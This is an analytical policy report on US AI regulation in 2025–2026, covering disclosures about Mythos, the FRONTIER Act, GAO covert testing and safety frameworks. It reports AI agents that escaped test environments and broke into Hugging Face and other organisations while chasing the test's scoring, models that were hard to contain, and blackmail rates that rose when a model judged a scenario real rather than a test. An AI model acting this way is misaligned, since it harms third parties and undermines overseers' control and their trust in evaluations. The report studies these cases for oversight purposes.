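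Officials' statements tie Mythos more clearly to the early alarm than to the order. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed on television that Bessent had explained the cyber risks to the bankers, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The order names neither Anthropic nor Mythos. Tom's Hardware noted that the New York Times, which first reported the plans, had quoted no one confirming that Mythos prompted them.

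The content of the order is better evidence that Mythos was the main cause. Every measure concerns computer security. None addresses biological weapons or models that deceive their developers, although companies had been publishing findings on both for at least a year. If the administration had changed its mind about AI safety in general, it would probably have included those dangers.

The order also resembles Project Glasswing. Both give selected defenders early access to powerful models and organise efforts to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over such work. But the company also says it worked closely with the government as officials developed the order's approach, so the resemblance could come from those private discussions as much as from the published project.

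CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release were already more than a year old. Mythos may have led to the agreements with three more companies, although the only evidence is the timing. Mythos is more likely to have led to the parts of the order that had no obvious precedent, such as the classified threshold for hacking ability.

The model could have found these flaws even if Anthropic had published nothing. The NSA used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in government software, according to the New York Times report, so it could have seen the danger for itself. A confidential briefing might have alarmed the White House just as much. But publishing the warning informed banks, security firms and foreign governments at the same time, which made it harder for officials to ignore. Anthropic also gave up revenue by refusing to sell the model, which made the warning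 more credible, though the publicity may have made up for some of the loss.

Outside assessments partly supported Anthropic's claims. Tom's Hardware reports that the UK's AISI found Mythos the most capable model on cybersecurity tasks, but not dramatically better than its competitors on every evaluation. The security firm AISLE found that open-source models could detect many of the same flaws. That weakens the claim that Mythos was unique, although Anthropic had also said that the model could exploit flaws as well as detect them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison considered the risks credible and the restriction reasonable.

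There is little sign that the British tests affected American policy, though they could have reassured officials who distrusted Anthropic. The order cites no tests. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the US government assesses frontier models itself.

Anthropic's disclosures had less to do with the June directive. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the new models with the White House. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but he said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. Both accounts could be true, since a call could have prompted the evaluation.

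Kessler said that CAISI does such assessments for the department. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers held that view before 12 June, it is hard to see how their work justified an emergency restriction, but they may have reached it only during the negotiations.

The directive therefore seems to have been prompted more by Amazon's private report than by anything Anthropic published. But Anthropic's April warning probably made the report more alarming. Officials had heard from Anthropic that a model of this class could do severe damage without safeguards, so any way around the safeguards could look like an emergency, even if the flaws it exposed were minor.

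### A change of policy or improvisation?

These months can be read as a success for disclosure. The administration had revoked Biden's reporting rules, but it then signed testing agreements with more companies and ordered its agencies to decide which models were dangerous. It also influenced a release without issuing an order. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to.

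But the change did not include binding rules for developers. Writing about the cancelled signing, Lee concluded that the administration's dislike of regulation had outweighed even a disclosure as striking as Mythos. That conclusion looked premature when Trump signed an order four days later, but the order was as voluntary as the draft and gave the government less time with each model.

Hendrix, by contrast, saw the response as improvised. Ten days after Trump ruled out compulsory licences under his order, Lutnick imposed one on a single company by letter. The two actions were legally compatible because Lutnick used export law, but companies had no way to predict the decision. Kessler told Congress that the directive had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters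 instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

The directive also hurt allies, some of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called it "baffling" that the administration would cut off friendly governments while loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight".

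Disclosure probably persuaded the government to act, but officials had no stable way to do so because they lacked a law designed for the purpose and an agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others only after the directive. The standard would score a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability.

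The improvised power may help enforce the order's voluntary framework. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can restrict who gets a model if its developer stays outside the framework. Developers therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, but they lack the fixed standards and right of appeal that a licensing law could provide.

The episode could also lead companies to say less in public about what their models can do. Anthropic had issued the starkest warning about its own model and then had to withdraw two products, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities, stayed on sale. But OpenAI still showed GPT-5.6's capabilities to the government before launching it, so companies may move their disclosures into private briefings rather than stop them.

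## What followed the reports of AI agents breaking into real systems?

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which noticed the break-in and told the public before OpenAI did. Anthropic reported its own models' break-ins. A developer can keep a worrying test result private, but the victim of a break-in may disclose it first. Officials could also dismiss a staged blackmail scenario much more easily than an attack on a real company, yet by early December Congress had still not passed a law on such incidents.

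### The espionage campaign of 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The company estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that the hackers stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret.

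People chose the targets and deceived Claude into helping, so the campaign is evidence of misuse, not misalignment. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It made the campaign public about two months after the first signs. Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account because the announcement named no victims and its figures came from the company's own investigation. The day after publishing, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

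The report had little visible effect on federal policy. Four weeks later Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists its aims as protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. In its announcement, Anthropic had recommended that companies share information about threats and use AI for defence, but it had not asked for a new law. An official could therefore reasonably have read the case as a crime that the company had already dealt with.

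### Break-ins by models under test

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking ability. Nobody had meant them to attack real organisations, and OpenAI believed it had isolated them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, complains that the public learned of the attack from Hugging Face, the victim, five days before OpenAI reported it.

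OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. On 26 August METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. This matters to regulators because it suggests that a badly behaved agent may do real damage while pursuing a trivial goal. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published its own report the same day. The two reports gave the public evidence beyond OpenAI's own account, although METR relied on OpenAI for free computing credits.

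On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month OpenAI also revealed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported, and OpenAI paused some training.

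| Case | Who revealed it first | How long the company took | What outsiders had to go on | What officials did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Anthropic | About two months from detection | Anthropic's account, with no victims named | No new federal rule |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | The victim | Eight days from the end of the attack; one day from identifying its agents | Reports by the victim, OpenAI, METR and Redwood | A Senate inquiry into OpenAI; a sponsor of a House bill cited the escape |
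| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models, 2026 | Anthropic | Three months or more from the earliest tests | Anthropic's account of the models and the damage | Calls for tighter rules after the incidents as a group |

OpenAI was slow to notice the attack but disclosed it soon after it did. The state laws' deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a deadline like theirs would not have made the disclosure come much sooner. Anthropic's case raises the same problem, because its tests had been going wrong since April. To shorten such delays, a law would have to make companies monitor their tests, or give someone else the means to do so.

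### Did officials treat self-reported cases differently?

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an AI system had just escaped "its own developer's testing environment" and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

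The three cases give only weak evidence that owning up earns a company gentler treatment, because they differ in so many other ways. OpenAI's incident was larger, had a well-known victim and came first. Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI, when lawmakers already had an example to talk about.

The order of events suggests that exposing one company's incident can lead a competitor to disclose its own. Anthropic's break-ins went back to April, but it announced them only after OpenAI's attack, which a victim had reported, became a scandal. The scandal may have led Anthropic to check its old tests, or Anthropic may have expected the news to come out anyway.

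The public warning that drew the widest response in Congress came from Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who announced in September that he was leaving the industry and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed, writing that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found the reaction broader than after earlier warnings from the two companies' staff. Those who responded included lawmakers who rarely spoke forcefully about AI, among them a few Republicans. Senator Ted Cruz talked about legislation on catastrophic risks, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session. The break-ins probably made lawmakers more receptive, since some agents had escaped human control only two months earlier.

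### An inquiry and a voluntary accord

On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure cannot have prompted it. The break-ins may since have changed what investigators ask.

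The FTC was also involved in the dispute over state laws, having voted on 1 July to seek comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

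The day before the FTC's inquiry was confirmed, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press describes it as largely voluntary measures that did not rule out regulation, while Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

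The accord is new mainly because of who joined it. Meta, which had not signed the EU's code of practice, now accepted, at least on paper, that outsiders should audit its safety work. The change was smaller for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already let outsiders test their models. On its own, the accord gives officials no new power over a company whose agents attack someone. It could still matter if a company publicly breaks its promise and Congress uses the breach to justify a law.

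### The June draft

The most developed federal bill grew out of a draft released before the July break-ins. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page text, for public comment. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking ability had persuaded her to back the draft, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. This is some of the clearest evidence in Washington that a company's disclosure influenced a particular legislator. It is stronger evidence that the disclosure won her support than that it shaped the text, much of which resembles the state laws.

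The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Licensed private auditors would examine the companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

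In exchange, states would lose for three years the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Congress had already rejected broader preemption proposals. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed.

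Two software and technology trade groups backed the draft. Unions and consumer advocates objected to its preemption of state laws, as did some AI safety groups that liked its other provisions. The Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that it would turn the states' minimum protections into a federal maximum.

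### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

The sponsors then split up the package. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Revision announced in November |
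|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Full text not released |
| **Deadline for incidents** | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | Wider reporting duties |
| **Outside check** | Audits twice a year | Annual audits for large developers; continuous assessment of the very largest | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
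| **Preemption** | State laws on developing models, for three years | New state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date | Only state laws weaker than the federal one |

The Act has three tiers. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish reports on its models and report incidents, whatever its revenue. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire an auditor every year. Once those figures reach $5 billion and $10 billion, a developer must retain a licensed verification organisation to assess it continuously. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies would be in the top tier.

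The text of the U.S. House bill defines critical safety incidents much as the state laws do, except that loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights count even if nobody is hurt. If an agent's escape from a test counts as loss of control, both OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to report their July cases to the Commerce Department. In its post, the Canary Institute reads the bill this way but asks the sponsors to define "loss of control" so that companies cannot argue otherwise. It also warns that reports could fall because a developer has trained its models not to escape, or because it has accidentally taught them to escape only when nobody is watching; the number of reports would not show which had happened.

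Officials would have few ways to question the reports they receive. A report must state the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, and later regulations could require more. The bill includes no subpoena power and no funding. The same post contrasts this with aviation, where one system collects confidential reports and a separate board investigates crashes and can demand evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, METR could investigate because OpenAI agreed to let it.

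The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after issuing a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The company could demand a quick hearing, and the government would have to prove its case. Auditors who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Only auditors of the very largest developers would have this duty, and the Secretary would not have to act on a referral.

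This would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the Act would have stopped Lutnick's directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because he relied on export law. A court would have to decide whether that counts as another way of controlling the same risk.

### The dispute over preemption

Trahan argued that the July bill would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive", partly because developers would have one national standard to follow. Its preemption of state law was narrower than the draft's but had no time limit. Supporters and critics described its reach differently. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that the bill would take precedence over new state laws, while the Canary Institute reported that the sponsors'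 summary lists existing laws in California, New York and Illinois among those it would override.

ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would preempt state rules immediately, although the licensed auditors meant to replace them would take years to set up. It also criticized the bill for dropping the draft's whistleblower protections and letting developers decide whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweigh the risks. The wait for auditors is a serious weakness, because for several years companies could face fewer duties than they do now. Delaying preemption until the auditors are ready would fix this.

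On 19 November Trahan announced a version with "floor preemption", under which a state law stays in force if it is more protective than the federal one. She has published a summary but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

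The change addresses many of the critics' objections but weakens the bargain that attracted industry, because companies would accept federal duties and still have to follow any stricter state rule. Someone would also have to decide which rules are stricter, which is difficult when a state might demand faster reports but less detail. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She needs Republican votes less in the new Congress than she did in July, but she will still need a president willing to sign the bill.

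### Which proposals came before the break-ins?

Congress was considering mandatory incident reporting well before the public knew of any escape. Besides the June draft, there was the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced by the end of June. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, stolen weights or attempts to evade human control, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Work on a Senate bill by Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar also began before any escape was public. Thune said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

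Between June and July, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. They more likely borrowed the new deadline from New York and Illinois, which already used it, than devised it in response to the attack on Hugging Face. Trahan's office dated its summary of the bill 21 July, only five days after Hugging Face's announcement. The attack does seem to have increased support for the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists five co-sponsors on the day of introduction, and the bill had 11 by mid-November.

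Some later proposals respond more directly to agents that attack people's systems. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) links the recent breaches to pressure for new cybersecurity law. It describes a bill by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would let people sue the developers and operators of agents over hacking. Trahan has a similar bill. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down.

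Other proposals go far beyond what the companies requested. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Their definition of superintelligence includes the ability to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The frontier developers had hoped for safety rules that let development continue, but reports of real break-ins also strengthened the people who want to stop it.

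### A finding made by government

In November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published evidence of danger that did not depend on company disclosures. In spring 2026 its staff had posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning an attack. They gave two of the chatbots a scenario about killing many people and the other two a scenario about damaging the electricity grid. All four at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators still got usable information from each within 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk (2026).

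After consulting experts, the GAO judged the plans made with the chatbots' help largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the plans also contained errors, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match a scheduled event. Investigators had used outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots' answers. Anthropic objected that without a comparison group using ordinary search, nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. The GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work. It also accepted that it had run too few tests to rank the companies.

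The study is good evidence that a determined user could get past the safeguards, but weak evidence of how much more dangerous that makes the user. In their defence, all four companies said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the result.

Covert testing has two advantages over a system card. The developers did not know about the tests, so they could not prepare for them or choose which results to publish. All four companies also faced scrutiny, whether or not they were candid. But the GAO did not disclose which chatbot gave which answers, and it withheld its prompts for safety. Customers and regulators therefore cannot tell whose safeguards were weakest, and the companies face less pressure to compete on safeguards.

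Officials can withhold bad news too. Kevin Walsh, who directs such audits at the GAO, said there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the study, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. In an earlier exercise, in October 2024, about 40 researchers working with a Commerce Department agency found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. The government never published the resulting report, reportedly to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The GAO answers to Congress, which probably made its study harder to withhold.

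The GAO made no recommendations. Senator Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who had requested the work, said Congress must act and promised an early hearing on AI safety. She is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in January, which would let her hold the hearing. She is also considering stricter testing requirements, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

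### After the midterm elections

Hassan will become a committee chair because the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

That figure does not show that 56% of voters were worried about rogue agents, because the question combined AI with data centres. Many people oppose data centres because of their demand for power and water, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict them. The figure also does not show which candidates these voters chose, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, in a September poll conducted before the vote by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans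 said AI was developing too fast.

The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. He wants federal transparency rules, independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protections. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus that plans to assess serious incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats intend to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

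As of early December, though, Congress had not agreed on a bill. The Associated Press found no consensus on which ideas could become law or on whether federal rules should override state ones. In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and thought the pieces of his package might reach a combined floor vote in December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January.

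A law limiting chip exports looked more likely to pass quickly. Leaders of both parties in the House supported using the annual defence bill to limit chip sales to China, after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset intensified scrutiny of the company's exports. The scandal came closer to changing federal law within weeks than the labs' safety reports had in more than a year, although Congress had been debating chip controls since long before the scandal.

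Predictions for 2027 differ. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". At a panel on 1 December, a privacy advocate did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and the head of a technology trade group expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose transparency bill failed after the White House opposed it, was not confident in Congress either (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session.

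## How much do the published findings tell a regulator?

Whatever Congress passes in 2027, officials will still judge frontier models largely by what developers write about them. An official with the power to restrict a new model, as the Secretary of Commerce would have under the FRONTIER Act, can learn from its system card which dangers the company tested for, whether it thinks the model has crossed any of the company's thresholds, and which safeguards it chose as a result. She can often compare the model with the company's previous one. That is enough to decide what to ask the company. To decide whether to restrict the model, she also needs to know how much harm it could do if its safeguards failed, how likely they are to fail, and whether a rival's model is just as dangerous.

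In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed the leading labs' disclosures and found that companies used different methods, rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards, and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. System cards have grown much longer since that review in March 2025, so some of these gaps may have narrowed.

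### Results with and without safeguards

An official needs both sets of results, as a hypothetical example shows. Testers give each of two models 100 harmful tasks, first with its safeguards off and then with them on.

| Harmful tasks completed, out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 80 | 10 |
| Safeguards on | 2 | 8 |

An official who sees only the results with safeguards on will think Model A is four times safer than Model B, while one who sees only the results with safeguards off will think it is eight times more dangerous. Model B is more dangerous when ordinary users make no effort to get round the safeguards, but Model A is far more dangerous if a thief steals its weights or an employee runs it without safeguards. An official who sees both sets of results might let the public use Model A if the company guards the weights closely. She might also tell Model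 B's developer to repair its safeguards, which stop only two harmful tasks in ten, though they have much less harm to prevent.

Besides both results, the official needs an estimate of how often a determined person gets past the safeguards. Suppose users get past them completely in a share q of their attempts. Out of 100 harmful tasks, Model A then completes 2(1 − q) + 80q and Model B completes 8(1 − q) + 10q. The two are equal when q is 6/76, or about 8%. Above that, Model A is more dangerous to the public as well. The GAO's undercover investigators got usable help from all four chatbots they tried, which suggests that q can be well above zero.

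The break-ins of 2026 happened with safeguards off. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" them in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models ran without the monitoring and classifiers used in the public versions, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). No one could have foreseen these incidents from results on the protected, public version of a model. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that labs' published tests may not have reflected how they actually use their models.

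Results from tests without safeguards are more sensitive than results from tests with safeguards, because criminals may learn from them which model is worth attacking or stealing. Bowen and colleagues want companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies and to meet a lower minimum standard for what they publish.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

An official can also check a company against its own safety framework, if the framework commits the company to anything definite. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The team came from SaferAI, an organisation that had rated AI companies before. It took 65 criteria from a scheme based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups.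 Within each group, it gave more weight to the criteria it thought mattered more. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice, 50% if it covered it moderately well, and 100% if it set an example for others.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision in the 12 frameworks for each criterion would have scored 54%.

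| Group of criteria | Median | Highest score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Anthropic's score of 34% measures it against a deliberately demanding standard, which Stelling and colleagues took from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. The score is not the share of the risk that Anthropic deals with. The gap between the median and the combined best provisions is more damaging to the companies, because it consists of promises that at least one competitor has already made. The gap is widest in governance, where a company could adopt existing methods from other industries without waiting for better science.

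The team scored what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a short document scores badly and a company can score well while breaking its promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. A company also gains points for having a danger threshold, even if the threshold is too high to be useful. This focus on wording affects the rankings. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores are partly out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that the team had scored.

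The scores on individual criteria are more useful to a regulator than the totals. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Almost none described a process for finding dangers nobody had yet thought of.

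Vague wording matters more now that SB 53 can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, because a company can hardly break a promise to consider something. xAI's draft framework set specific danger thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, left them all out. SB 53 was not yet in force, so it cannot explain the change, but it now gives every developer another reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold the company to account.

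### Models that companies use internally

Developers use their newest models for their own research before releasing them. A misaligned model used this way could distort safety research, hide flaws in important code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. The state laws require companies to provide confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but do not specify which facts about that use companies must report.

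Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, proposed a list in April. It covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as research, testing or generating training data, even if customers can use the model too. The questions fall under four headings: what the models can do, what the company uses them for, how it protects against them, and who is in charge. Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions that they think are useful to officials and cheap for companies to answer:

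- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it finds some?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to the system that trains new models does a human expert review, and how?

A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. It would publish a general account and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators. Some of this is feasible, because Anthropic has already volunteered similar facts about Mythos Preview. It disclosed that it spent 24 hours testing the model for misalignment before letting staff use it widely, and that staff reported getting about four times as much done with it on average.

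Publishing some answers could do harm. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to automated research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest giving such figures to officials in confidence. They did not estimate how much staff time the reports would take, though they expect most of it to go into setting up the system.

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them. This seems optimistic, since a false statement harms a company only if someone discovers it, and outsiders see much less of an internal model than of one on sale. They also want stronger outside checks, and point to a review in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable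 internal models.

Reports of staff unease in November made the lack of information look more serious. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some of the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

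Mills did not name her sources, give test results, or say how many employees she meant by "many." Her account is therefore good evidence of serious disagreement within the companies but much weaker evidence about any particular model. Neither company denied having a problem. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic told her that it might slow down or hold models back, and that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

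Some people at both companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would reduce the risk of misuse by the public, but system cards would no longer cover the most powerful models. Officials would then have to depend on confidential summaries with little information about how a company uses its models.

### What an honest company may not know

Better disclosure rules cannot make a company report what its own tests missed. A test may miss dangerous behaviour because the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Suppose this is why Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs when it judged the scene real and in only 6.5% when it judged it a test. A model that recognised the test a fifth of the time would then blackmail in about 45% of all runs. If a later version was just as likely to blackmail when it judged the scene real, but recognised the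 test nine times in ten, its overall rate would drop to about 11%. An official comparing the two system cards would wrongly conclude that the model had become much safer.

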